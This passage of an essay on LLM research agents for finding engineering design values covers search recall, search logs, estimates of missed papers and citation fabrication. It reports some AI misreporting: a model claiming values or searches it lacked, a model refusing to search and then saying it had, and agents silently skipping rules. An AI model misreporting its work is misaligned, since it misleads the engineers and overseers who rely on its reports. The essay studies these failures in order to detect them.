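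The agent needs a way to report that it has no admissible value. In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026), a small model extracted the settings of published quantum-mechanical calculations into a form that required an entry in every field. Where a setting was missing, the model sometimes filled in a standard default. In 30 instances (5.7 percent), it marked a value as reported although the quotation it gave as support said the value was not reported. An automatic check caught these cases. A stronger model would probably make this mistake less often, but without a "not found" option, no model can answer correctly when the value is missing.

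The remedy takes little effort. The extraction prompt in *Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys* (2025) instructs the model to write "Not found" for a missing parameter and gives an example. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) reports that an explicit rule against made-up data seemed to work across 30 papers. The system of Li and colleagues enforces the limit in its workflow, which starts writing the report only if the search has produced valid evidence.

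If the agent finds no value that meets every requirement, it should say so and list the closest values with the requirement each one fails. For example, a measurement may be for the right composite but at 25 °C instead of 100 °C. The designer can then relax the requirement, ask the supplier or pay for a test. The agent should also list the searches it ran, because finding nothing after two queries is weak evidence that no suitable value has been published.

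## Searching for papers and estimating what was missed

To judge an agent's answer, or a "not found" result, an engineer has to know how the agent searched and roughly how many suitable papers it missed.

### Keywords, embeddings and citations

Most searches start with keywords. The agent sends a few words to a scholarly index, and a formula such as BM25 ranks the papers by how often they contain those words, with more weight for rare words. The index often covers only titles and abstracts, so a search for "thermal conductivity" may miss a paper on epoxy curing that reports a conductivity in a table.

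The wording of a query strongly affects whether an agent finds the right paper. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, gave an agent 540 questions, each describing one paper, and an index of 3.16 million records to search. The agent's results included the right paper for 38 percent of the questions when it was told to paste in the whole question, and for 88 percent when it wrote its own short keyword queries. The agent would probably do worse with an ordinary index, because target papers made up half of the full texts that Li and Zhao added to theirs.

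A keyword search with modern terms may miss old papers that use different terminology. Romanov and colleagues found that the terminology of 1980s articles caused some models to make mistakes even when they were given the article.

Similarity search can find papers that use different vocabulary from the query. A model turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A query about boron nitride can then match a paper about "white graphite". But a paper on a similar subject isn't always useful. For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 computer scientists which earlier papers had helped their projects or could have helped. The best embedding search of a collection of 191,000 papers put 48 percent of the papers they identified in its top 20 results. Agents that could call an embedding search repeatedly reached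 42 percent. Those agents used older models, but an agent built on Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data may have included the finished papers, reached only 51 percent.

These percentages don't carry over to design values, because inspiration is harder to recognise than a conductivity measurement. But Kim and colleagues' explanation is more general: however many queries an agent writes, each one goes through the same kind of similarity ranking.

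Citation searching depends less on vocabulary than database searching does, since researchers who use different names for a material may still cite each other. Searching *backward* means following a paper's reference list, and searching *forward* means finding later papers that cite it. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software-testing research, included 54 studies from database searches. One round of citation searching in both directions from those 54 added 29 more, about a third of the final set.

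In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) measured the gain from backward searching on 250 computer-science papers. To recover each paper's reference list, their system reads the paper, writes ten keyword queries and sends them to three indexes. It then follows the references of every result, three levels deep.

Keyword search alone recovered less than 20 percent of the references, however long the list of candidates. Adding citation searching raised recall above 80 percent, but only with a list of about 10,000 candidates. Sahu and colleagues call the improvement an order-of-magnitude gain, which is fair for lists of the same length. Among the first 1,000 candidates, recall rose from 1.9 to 51.9 percent. *Searching for studies*, a guide for systematic reviewers, estimates that a person can scan 120 abstracts an hour, so scanning 10,000 would take about two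 working weeks. The system also followed citations only backward, from a paper to the works it cites, and a backward search from a 2015 paper can't reach a 2024 measurement that corrects it.

*Reranking* makes a long list usable by having a second, slower model score each candidate against the question and put the best first. In this experiment, the best reranker put 22 percent of the references in the first 100. The rerankers saw only each candidate's title and abstract, so, like a keyword search, they could not detect a value that appeared only in a table.

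Some of the shortfall may come from using human reference lists as the target, which Sahu and colleagues conclude are not a clean ground truth. A language model they used as a judge rated only 51 percent of the human authors' references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 to 88 percent of the best rerankers' top choices. The human authors were also 2.5 times as likely as the best rerankers to cite a direct collaborator.

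That seems right, but the judge isn't a reliable standard either. It too saw only the title and abstract of each cited paper, and it gave low scores to software and methods that authors often have good reason to cite. The same could happen with design values, because the paper that supplies the density used to calculate a conductivity may have an abstract about something else. A better test would use papers that experts have confirmed contain the value.

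### Passages, tables and scanned pages

Even when a system finds the right document, it may give the model only part of it. Many systems split documents into passages, compute an embedding for each one and pass on only the best matches. *DesignQA* (2024) tested this on the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a student competition to design and build a racing car. The system split the rulebook into passages of 250 tokens (somewhat under 200 words) and usually gave the model 15 of them.

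On one task, quoting a rule given its number, GPT-4o scored 0.88 out of 1 with the whole rulebook in its input and 0.19 with the retrieved passages. Supplying the whole rulebook can cost up to 25 times as much, and a large collection of papers wouldn't fit in the input.

*MCERF* (Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the loss to text extraction, which discards the page layout. Its system keeps each page as an image and compares the question with small patches of that image. This raised GPT-4o's score from 0.19 to 0.61 and GPT-5-mini's from 0.14 to 0.93. Adding a keyword search, which is suited to finding exact rule numbers, raised GPT-5-mini's score to 0.95.

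Splitting a paper into passages can also separate a table from its caption. If the caption contains the words "in-plane" and the numbers fall into the next passage, the model may receive a correct conductivity without its direction.

A second task was to list every rule on a topic, such as suspension. The best score was only 0.56, and GPT-4o with the whole rulebook scored 0.42. The scores are low partly because the scoring penalises an answer that lists sub-rules when the answer key lists the rule above them. But Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues point out that no fixed number of retrieved pages can guarantee complete coverage. An engineer who wants the spread of published values needs a broad set of papers, and *Inspire* (2026) similarly reports that agents recover a single relevant paper more readily than a broad set.

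Filtering pages with a quick first pass can reduce accuracy. When Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues had a faster model pick 30 of the 140 pages before the detailed comparison, accuracy on one type of question fell from 0.75 to 0.56, while each question took only 11 percent less time.

Software has to convert scanned papers to text before an agent can read them. This step corrupted the exponents in two of the old papers that Romanov and colleagues used, an error that can change a value by a factor of ten or more. Agents also can't open some papers because websites block automated access. In the logs of Yu and colleagues, this happened in 6 to 8 percent of steps on three of four test sets. An agent that can't open a paper may still cite it based on its abstract or another paper's summary.

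### Seven agents and 19 known papers

Romanov and colleagues ran the test closest to a search for design values. Niederer, one of the three researchers, had co-written a 2006 review that tabulated how strongly calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein, using data from 19 primary papers. The researchers gave seven deep research agents the same prompt, which asked for up to 20 primary papers from before 2005 and the binding measurements in them. They ran each agent five times.

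Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average recall, at 53.7 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 38.9 percent and Edison QA3, a specialised literature agent, at 29.5 percent. These figures are low, but they improve on the 2025 work that Romanov and colleagues cite, in which searches with language models missed 68 to 96 percent of the relevant studies.

Opus, the best agent, was also erratic, finding 7 of the 19 papers (37 percent) in its worst run and 14 (74 percent) in its best. Gemini 3.1 Pro found between 1 and 7 (5 to 37 percent). GPT-5.5 varied much less. An engineer who runs an agent once can't tell whether the run was good or bad.

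Opus returned about 20 papers per run, so roughly half of them were not on the review's list. Some of these may be good measurements that the review left out, so the objection of Sahu and colleagues may partly apply here too. It doesn't apply to the papers that the agents missed. All 19 papers on the list are in the references of one published review, so an agent that found the review and followed its references could have recovered the whole list.

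Romanov and colleagues suggest that access to papers may explain part of the gap. Of the real papers the agents cited, 37 percent were closed or paywalled, but for Edison the share was only 9 percent. Edison seems to draw mainly on open papers, and an agent that does this would tend to miss older measurements behind paywalls.

Two of the seven agents invented references. Qwen3.7-Plus made up 27 of its 60 unique citations (45 percent), and GLM-5.2 made up 20 of 69 (29 percent). The other five invented none. Of Qwen's 33 citations to real papers, 31 had errors in the authors, year or journal, which left two correct citations. An engineer can largely avoid invented references by choosing a different agent, but none of the seven had good recall.

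Systems that found more papers didn't always find more values. With all five runs pooled, GPT-5.5 recovered 45 percent of one kind of binding constant and 48 percent of the other, compared with 40 and 32 percent for Opus. Report length was also a poor guide to how many values a system found. Edison's reports averaged about 10,000 words, twice as long as those from Opus and GPT-5.5.

### What the search log is for

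In another part of their study, Romanov and colleagues asked models to look up the field's terminology before writing instructions for extraction. They report that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently refused to search and typically claimed that it had. Readers can't tell from a model's answer whether it searched, but the software that runs the search tool can log each query, so they can check the log instead.

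Logs also show when an agent takes shortcuts. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) recorded 36 runs in which two agents compared Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 never used its tool for opening web pages. It wrote all 18 of its reports from search results, although they cited 35 sources on average. An agent that looked for a design value this way would report a number without having read the paper's methods section.

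A search needs a log as well as written rules. *PARIS* (2026), which describes a system for systematic reviews, warns that an agent can silently skip a rule that exists only as an instruction. In one run, a template limited the first round to the first page of results for each query, although another rule called for every page. The paper also reports that numbers written by agents were the least reliable part of a run. If a report gives a count of the papers screened, ordinary code should calculate it from the log.

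Li and Zhao used logs to find out where each search had failed. The table gives the number of questions with each outcome.

| What happened | Whole question as query | Short keyword queries |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gave the correct answer | 96 | 133 |
| The right paper never appeared, and the agent never tried to read it | 333 | 64 |
| The right paper appeared, but the agent never tried to read it | 67 | 277 |
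| The agent tried to read the right paper but answered wrongly | 44 | 66 |

Better queries mostly fixed the first kind of failure, but many of those questions then failed in the second way. Even when the right paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent never read it in 47 percent of cases. Li and Zhao tried forcing the agent to look inside an unread paper after each search. The agent made 27 percent more attempts to read, but it reached the right paper on only 199 questions, up from 191, and accuracy stayed at 24.6 percent. In cases like these, having a person go through the unread results may help more than another search.

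Agents also fail in different ways. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 of 100 tasks on one test set, while MiroThinker-30B, a small open model, wrote ineffective queries in 47 of 100 tasks on another. GPT-5-mini needs a rule about when it may stop, and MiroThinker-30B needs help with its search terms.

A useful log contains every query word for word, with the date and the index searched. It also contains the number of results, how many of them the agent saw, which papers the agent opened, and which it couldn't open and why.

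### Running the same search again

Since runs vary, an engineer may want to repeat the search and pool the results. How much this adds depends on the agent and the question. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. The median overlap between two reports, measured as the web addresses they shared divided by all distinct addresses across the two, was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports had about two in common.

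The reports agreed somewhat more on the things they named, such as products, organisations and hacking groups, with a median overlap of 0.12. In most categories, new names were still appearing at a steady rate in the tenth run. The exceptions were hacking groups and geopolitical actors, which Pykälä and Kaski describe as small, well-known sets. The papers that measure one composite at 100 °C are also a small set, so repeated runs should converge on them sooner. If the runs don't converge, the question may be too vague.

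Repeated runs can overlap heavily and still miss relevant papers. In Sharma and Suchdev's experiment, pairs of reports from the Claude agent shared 5 percent of their sources, and pairs from an OpenAI agent shared 44 percent. The OpenAI agent's overlap was higher because almost all its citations went to the same nine documents. More runs may never find a relevant paper outside such a set. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues had a similar result with the racing rulebook, where combining five passes of retrieval and reasoning gave the same 0.56 as a single pass.

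### Estimating how many papers remain

The simplest check is whether a search finds papers that the engineer already knows are relevant. In the literature review *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), the search found 145 of 146 such papers. However, the reviewers acknowledge that this isn't an independent test, because they developed their search terms using papers that earlier searches had missed. An engineer who wants an independent test should set aside a few known papers before anyone writes a query.

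Capture-recapture can estimate how many papers a search missed without a list of known papers. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones appear in a second catch. *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) applies the method to papers.

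Suppose one search finds 12 suitable papers, a second finds 10, and 6 are in both. The second search found 6 of the first search's 12, which is half. If it also found half of all the suitable papers, then its 10 papers are half of the total, and the total is 20. In general, with n₁ and n₂ papers found and m shared,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the searches found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different papers, so about 4 remain unseen.

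With numbers this small, the estimate is rough and somewhat biased. Spoor and colleagues recommend a version by Chapman for small samples:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives an estimate of 19.4 papers, and their variance formula gives an upper 95 percent limit of about 25. The search may have missed no papers, or as many as nine.

The method assumes that a paper found by one search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Two searches of the same index break this assumption. If 40 suitable papers exist but the index contains only 20 of them, two searches could find 12 and 10 papers with 6 in common, and the estimate would be 20. That is right for the index but only half the real total, because neither search could have found the other 20.

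Some papers in the index are also easier to find than others. If both searches tend to find the same prominent papers, and have 9 in common instead of 6, the estimated total falls to 13.3. The searches would then have found 13 different papers between them, so the set would look complete. Two runs of one agent are likely to have both problems.

Spoor and colleagues avoided much of this by comparing a search of Medline, a medical database, with a hand search of every issue of a diabetes journal. The hand search missed articles through human error, while Medline missed articles with poor indexing or uninformative abstracts, so the two were unlikely to miss the same ones. They estimated that 160 articles on clinical trials existed and that the two searches together had missed 2.

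For a design value, one agent could run keyword searches while another follows citations from a review, with neither seeing the other's results. If the second agent were told to avoid papers the first had found, the overlap would shrink and the estimate would be too high. Only papers that meet the specification should count. For two typical reports from Pykälä and Kaski's experiment, the formula gives about 3,000 sources (79 × 79 / 2), but this doesn't measure how many of them an engineer would need.

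The engineer can now decide to stop searching once the upper limit leaves no more unseen papers than the design can tolerate, say two. In the example, nine papers could still be missing after two searches, so a third search is needed, preferably of a different kind. Suppose it finds 14 papers, of which 12 are among the 16 already known. With those 16 as the first catch and the 14 as the second, Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 18.6 papers, with an upper limit of about 20. The three searches have found 18 papers, so about two at most should remain, and the engineer can stop.

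Researchers have not tested this kind of rule much. Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009) tried capture-recapture on a systematic review and concluded that it can estimate how close a search is to complete, but asked for more studies before anyone relies on it to decide when to stop. The estimate also depends on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a review for which one model estimated 82 missing articles and another 127. A high estimate is still a good reason to keep searching, but a low one is weaker evidence that the search is complete, because two searches that tend to miss the same papers would also produce a low estimate.

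## Why language models invent references, and how often

Most of the agents that Romanov and colleagues tested invented no references, but those agents could search. Models that answer from memory invent references much more often.

### The form without the fact

A reference follows a strict pattern of surnames, year, title, journal, volume and pages. Training text contains millions of examples, so a model learns the pattern well, along with which surnames, title words and journals tend to go with research on epoxy. The details of any one paper appear far less often. If the model has only partly memorised a reference, it can still fill in the missing parts with plausible details.

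*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) describes a case where GPT-4.1 was asked for papers on a marketing technique and produced a neatly formatted reference to an article that doesn't exist. Some of the surnames, the first part of the title and the journal seem to come from different real publications, but the rest of the title and the numbers match nothing.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a language model will invent some facts as a result of its first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate the statistics of text, even if that text contains no errors. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a rule. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of them appear only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing,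 about 20 percent of the birthday statements in a fresh batch of similar text would not appear in the training text. A model that imitates the text accurately will also produce birthdays it was not trained on about 20 percent of the time. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model has no information about which of the 365 possible dates is right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know":

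error rate ≥ singleton rate − small corrections

The singleton rate is the share of training facts that appear exactly once. One of the corrections measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies. This correction can be large after later training, so the bound may not constrain a finished model, for example one that declines to answer.

The theorem gives no reason for a model to get references wrong, because references are rarely singletons. Kalai and Vempala point out that authors and publishers advertise their papers, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. They suggest that models may invent references because of limited capacity, since a model's parameters have to store a great deal else.

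Niimi's main experiment fits that explanation. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, to name five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were correct, 68 were real papers with wrong details and 17 were invented. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, which Niimi used as a rough measure of how often the paper appears in training text. The turning point was at around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced references almost word for word. Titles and first authors needed the least repetition, and journals and page numbers needed far more.

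These thresholds are rough because they come from one model and about 80 papers. Still, a paper that measures the conductivity of one composite may have a few dozen citations, which is below both thresholds.

The theorem may apply more directly to design values than to references, because a paper's title appears in many places, while a conductivity in one of its tables may appear nowhere else. A model without search could therefore name the right paper but give the wrong conductivity.

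### Why models guess

After the first stage of training, developers tune a model, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this tuning because most benchmarks reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

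They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and the same guess is worth

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8 points

so abstaining is better. This is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues didn't test whether new scoring rules would reduce invented references.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only two of the 26 models ever declined to give a reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, about 10 percent of all responses, but it gave a reference only about half the time, so roughly one in five of its references must have been fabricated. An engineer should still prefer a model that declines, because a missing reference can't mislead anyone the way a fabricated one can.

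Training models to search may make them invent more references when they can't search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares four open models from 2025 with their 2026 successors, all without internet access. The newer models cited far more, and the number of fake references per answer rose in all four pairs, several-fold in three of them. The researchers suggest that developers now reward models for citing what they find with search tools, and that the models keep writing citations when the tools are missing. They call this a hypothesis, since the two generations also differ in size and training data. If it's right, an agent whose search tool fails during a task may keep citing as if the tool still worked, so the software that runs the agent should stop the task when the tool fails.

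### How often models invent references from memory

Fabrication rates vary too much between models for an average to be useful. Across the 26 models in the biomedical test, the rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.4 percent. For the five first released in 2026, it was 35.3 percent, and only 31.8 percent of responses were correct in every detail. Among models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest gave the fewest references that the researchers could verify.

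*AI-assisted peer review* summarises an earlier experiment by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18 percent. Among the references to real works, 43 percent of GPT-3.5's and 24 percent of GPT-4's had substantive errors. The topics and tasks differed from those given to the 2026 models, so the higher figure for the 2026 models doesn't show that models have become worse.

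In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten models without search on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and checked 69,557 references against three databases. His "hallucination rates" range from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Structural engineering had the highest rate of the four fields, at 50.1 percent, and AI the lowest, at 26.6 percent. Naser attributes this to structural engineers publishing mostly in subscription journals, which leave fewer traces online. He also cites an experiment by Linardon and colleagues, in which GPT-4o fabricated 6 percent of references on major depression but 28 to 29 percent on less familiar disorders.

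Naser's rates overstate how often models invent references. His software scored each reference from 0 to 100 for its similarity to a database record, and he counted everything below 80 as hallucinated. But 58.3 percent of the references he counted as hallucinated scored between 65 and 79. When a model with web search checked a sample of 75 from that range, it classified 71 as real. If every reference in that range is counted as real, the rates fall to between 9.3 and 23.8 percent, depending on the model.

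Another 31 percent of the "hallucinated" references scored between 50 and 64, and only 6 percent resembled nothing in the databases. Naser treats the 31 percent as corrupted versions of real titles, but titles in the same field share so many words that an invented title could score just as high. The audit therefore can't cleanly separate fabricated references from corrupted ones.

The overall rates are too low because some prompts gave the model a list of real papers to choose from, which makes invention unlikely. When the models had to rely on memory, the rate by the strict count was 55.0 percent for classic papers and 74.1 percent for recent ones. Asking a model without search for the latest measurements is therefore riskier than asking it for classic papers.

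In a control condition, Naser told the models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a citation. Naser also concludes from this that models invent references only when asked, but the result mainly shows that the models followed instructions.

Repeating requests gives better evidence of why models invent references. Naser ran each request three times. References that a model gave in only one run matched a real paper 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for those it gave in at least two. The lists of real papers may have inflated the second figure, but we would expect this pattern if models recall real references and invent the rest.

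These results may not hold for the strongest models, since Naser left out the largest ones, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 by both the strict and the lenient count.

### What search changes

A model with web search can find the real reference, but it still has to write it out. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* measures how well GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash write references when they can search the web. The researchers chose 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave each model a paper's title and first author and asked for the reference in BibTeX, a format with a separate field for each detail.

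The models got 83.6 percent of the fields right, but only 50.9 percent of the entries were right in every field. Omission was the most common fault, with 10.1 percent of fields missing, while 1.8 percent had fabricated contents. The experiment shows that models with search often make errors in references to real papers, but it couldn't measure how often they invent a whole paper, because every request named a real one.

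The models were least accurate on new papers. They got 92.7 percent of bibliographic fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0 percent for rarely cited ones and 65.0 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy on page numbers alone fell from 93.2 percent for highly cited papers to 41.4 percent for new ones. The models ran a search for more than 97 percent of the new papers, so a failure to search can't explain the drop.

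The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they search. A model may find the right paper and then write some of the details from memory, which works for a famous paper but not for a new one. That's plausible, but the search tools don't show whether a model copied a detail from a page or recalled it. Search engines may also not have indexed some of the newest papers. The choice of system clearly matters too. Gemini, which consulted the fewest sources, got 83.4 percent of the fields right for new papers, while GPT-5 and Claude got 56.9 and 54.7 percent.

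Kalai and colleagues note that their argument about grading also applies when a search finds nothing useful, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know".

The BibTeX researchers also tested a program, clibib, that looks up the paper in bibliographic databases and returns the stored record, which the model then uses to revise its first attempt. This raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9 to 78.3 percent and introduced errors into only 0.8 percent of the fields that had been correct. That error rate was 4.8 percent when GPT-5 and Claude had to search and call clibib in the same step. The researchers had used clibib to build much of their answer key, so the test probably overstates how well it works. Clibib also rarely helped when the model had found the wrong paper.

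The table compares the tests that separate fabricated references from real ones with wrong details. The comparison is rough because the tests use different definitions of an error, and Niimi's counts even a wrong page number as one.

| Models | Search | Fabricated (percent) | Real work, wrong details (percent) | Fully correct (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 55 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-4 | No | 18 | 20 | 62 |
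| GPT-4.1 | No | 17 | 68 | 15 |
| Five models from 2026, biomedicine | No | 35 | Up to 33, perhaps including refusals | 32 |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Not measured | 49, including missing details | 51 |

### What reached print

Authors can remove invented references before they publish, so these rates don't show how many end up in the literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers were preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and journal articles from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research. Software looked for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, set aside entries that weren't academic works, and tried Google Scholar for the rest.

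Some titles had no match even before ChatGPT, because databases have gaps and software misreads references. Zhao and colleagues treated that earlier rate as ordinary error and counted only the rise above it as invention. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. Assuming the trends continued to December, they estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025. Almost two thirds of the August count comes from PubMed Central, where they checked only a tenth of recent papers, so the total depends heavily on that sample.

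This method can't identify which unmatched references were invented, or rule out that some other change after 2022 caused the rise. But papers with more signs of AI-written text also had more unmatched references, which is consistent with language models causing most of the rise. The estimate leaves out corrupted references with real titles, and Zhao and colleagues consider it conservative.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes a different approach, which Topaz and colleagues used in an audit for *The Lancet*. The audit covered 97.1 million references that had a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number. Topaz and colleagues compared each reference with the record behind its identifier. If the two didn't match, they searched for the title in four databases, and if it wasn't in any of them, they classed the reference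 as fabricated. They used AI-assisted screening and manual checks to help remove false alarms.

Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers couldn't determine the cause but named three possibilities: paper mills (businesses that produce papers for sale), deliberate misconduct, and uncritical use of AI. These can overlap, since paper mills can also use language models.

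Both audits cover PubMed Central, but the *Lancet* figures for 2025 work out to roughly one fabricated reference in 16,000, while the August rate from Zhao and colleagues is about one in 370. Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* method can catch an invented reference only if it carries a false identifier or one that belongs to another paper. Practical Neurology notes that the audit estimated how many of its flagged references were fabricated, but not how many it missed. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured, meanwhile, may include real works that the databases lack. The steep rise is therefore better established than the exact rate.

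Manual checks give much smaller numbers but more certainty about each case. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 3 invented references in papers from one computing-education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3 percent of the papers contained them. Another 229 references looked wrong only because of faults in the publisher's data. An automated count without a baseline or a manual check could mistake these for inventions.

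### Invented references that agents can find

Once an invented reference is in a paper, it often stays there. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of non-existent references in arXiv submissions get past the moderators. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. Some of these may be real works missing from the databases, and an editor would have no reason to remove those.

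Other authors then copy the invented references. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has indexed only from reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. Their own audit would have missed an invented title that enough papers had copied, because they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it.

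Invented references may also enter the training text of later models. This doesn't seem to be a major cause of new inventions yet, since the 26 models in the biomedical test rarely repeated fabrications already in circulation. Agents can pick up invented references sooner through retrieval, because they can read a paper's reference list on the day the paper appears.

Suppose a real review gives a composite's conductivity as 5.6 W/m·K and credits the number to an article that doesn't exist. An agent that follows the review's references can't open the article, but it may find two other papers that cite it, take that as confirmation, and copy the reference into its report. Improving the model's memory wouldn't prevent this, because the agent has reproduced its source accurately. A human reviewer might not notice either. Zhao and colleagues found that when an invented reference lists real researchers,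 they tend to be more productive and more highly cited than the researchers listed in real references.

The agent could correctly cite the review instead, but the designer would still have no measurement to look up and no way to find out whether 5.6 applies in the plane or through the thickness.

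## Checking that a cited work exists

An agent can copy an invented reference from a real review, so finding a title in other papers' reference lists doesn't prove that the work exists. The check has to find the work itself, or a record of it from a publisher, library or registry. Ordinary code can do most of this before anyone spends time reading.

### The procedure

1. Resolve the identifier. For most journal articles this is a DOI, which the software looks up at doi.org. If the reference has no DOI, or the lookup fails, go to step 3.
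2. Compare the title, authors, year and journal in the registry's record with those in the reference. If they agree, go to step 4.
3. Search for the title in a second index, then a third, and compare again.
4. Open the full text and check that its first page has the right title and authors.
5. Store the identifier, the registry's record, the date and a hash of the file in the source record.

Even earlier, software can quickly check whether the agent retrieved the papers it cites. *MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) describes an agent that finds the magnetic order of materials and has to work from papers it retrieved. If its answer cites any other paper, the software returns the answer once for correction.

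A failed lookup in step 1 doesn't prove that the citation was invented. Crossref's guide *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025) explains that publishers sometimes print a DOI and never register it. A registered DOI can also lead to an error page because the publisher moved the article. Some fake DOIs are easy to spot because a real one starts with "10.", a number of four or five digits and a slash. Entering only that first part at doi.org shows which agency is responsible for the DOI. This helps because Crossref is one of 12 agencies that register DOIs, and a search of its records can miss a DOI from another agency.

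A DOI that resolves may belong to a different paper, so step 2 needs a rule for how far two titles may differ. One common measure divides the number of words the titles share by the number of distinct words across both. Leaving out "of", "Thermal conductivity of boron nitride epoxy composites" and "Cure kinetics of boron nitride epoxy composites" share four of eight words and score 0.5. The correction program in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* sets its threshold at 0.3, so this pair would pass, although a model then compares the titles again. The researchers required 0.85 for title searches when they built their answer key, and that higher threshold seems safer in a field where titles share many words.

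For step 4, *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a sensible search order: files the user already has, then lookups by identifier, then open-access indexes, then Google Scholar. The program stops at the first valid PDF and compares the file's embedded metadata and first-page title with the reference.

The hash in step 5 is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. If the file changes, so does the hash, so a reviewer can confirm months later that they have the version the agent read. (Some publishers stamp each download with a date or a customer's name, and two copies of the same article can then have different hashes.)

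| Result | What it means | What to do with the value |
|---|---|---|
| Match, and the full text opens | The work exists and the file is the right one | Check whether the source supports it |
| Partial match | Usually a real work with wrong details | Copy the registry's record if the differences are minor; ask a person if the title or authors conflict |
| No match | An invented work, or a real one that the indexes lack | Hold it while a person looks elsewhere |
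| Record found, but no access to the text | The work exists, but nobody has read it for this design | Hold it until someone gets a copy |

Most partial matches should be easy to repair. In the BibTeX experiment, 1,372 references had at least one error, and 65 percent of these had only one or two wrong or missing details. Only 14 had three or more details from a different work.

### Dead pages and invented pages

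Agents often cite a web address without a DOI. Rao and colleagues measured how often such addresses fail. They first analysed existing answers to 100 research questions from two deep research agents and eight models with search. They report 53,090 addresses in this set, but the totals for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the original collection. They then put experts' questions from 32 fields to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which returned 168,021 addresses.

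Their software requested each page. If the server returned an error or didn't respond, the software looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, and if it found none, it counted the address as invented.

Across the ten systems, 5 to 18 percent of addresses didn't resolve, and 3 to 13 percent were invented by this definition. On the experts' questions, 8.2 percent didn't resolve overall, and 6.1 percent didn't resolve in engineering and technology. Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented addresses lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that blocked automated visitors. But real pages that the archive never copied count as invented, which pushes the figures up.

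The two deep research agents invented 10.7 percent of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8 percent for the simpler systems. The higher rate comes mostly from Google's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the two agents' addresses and invented 13.3 percent of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 percent, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems.

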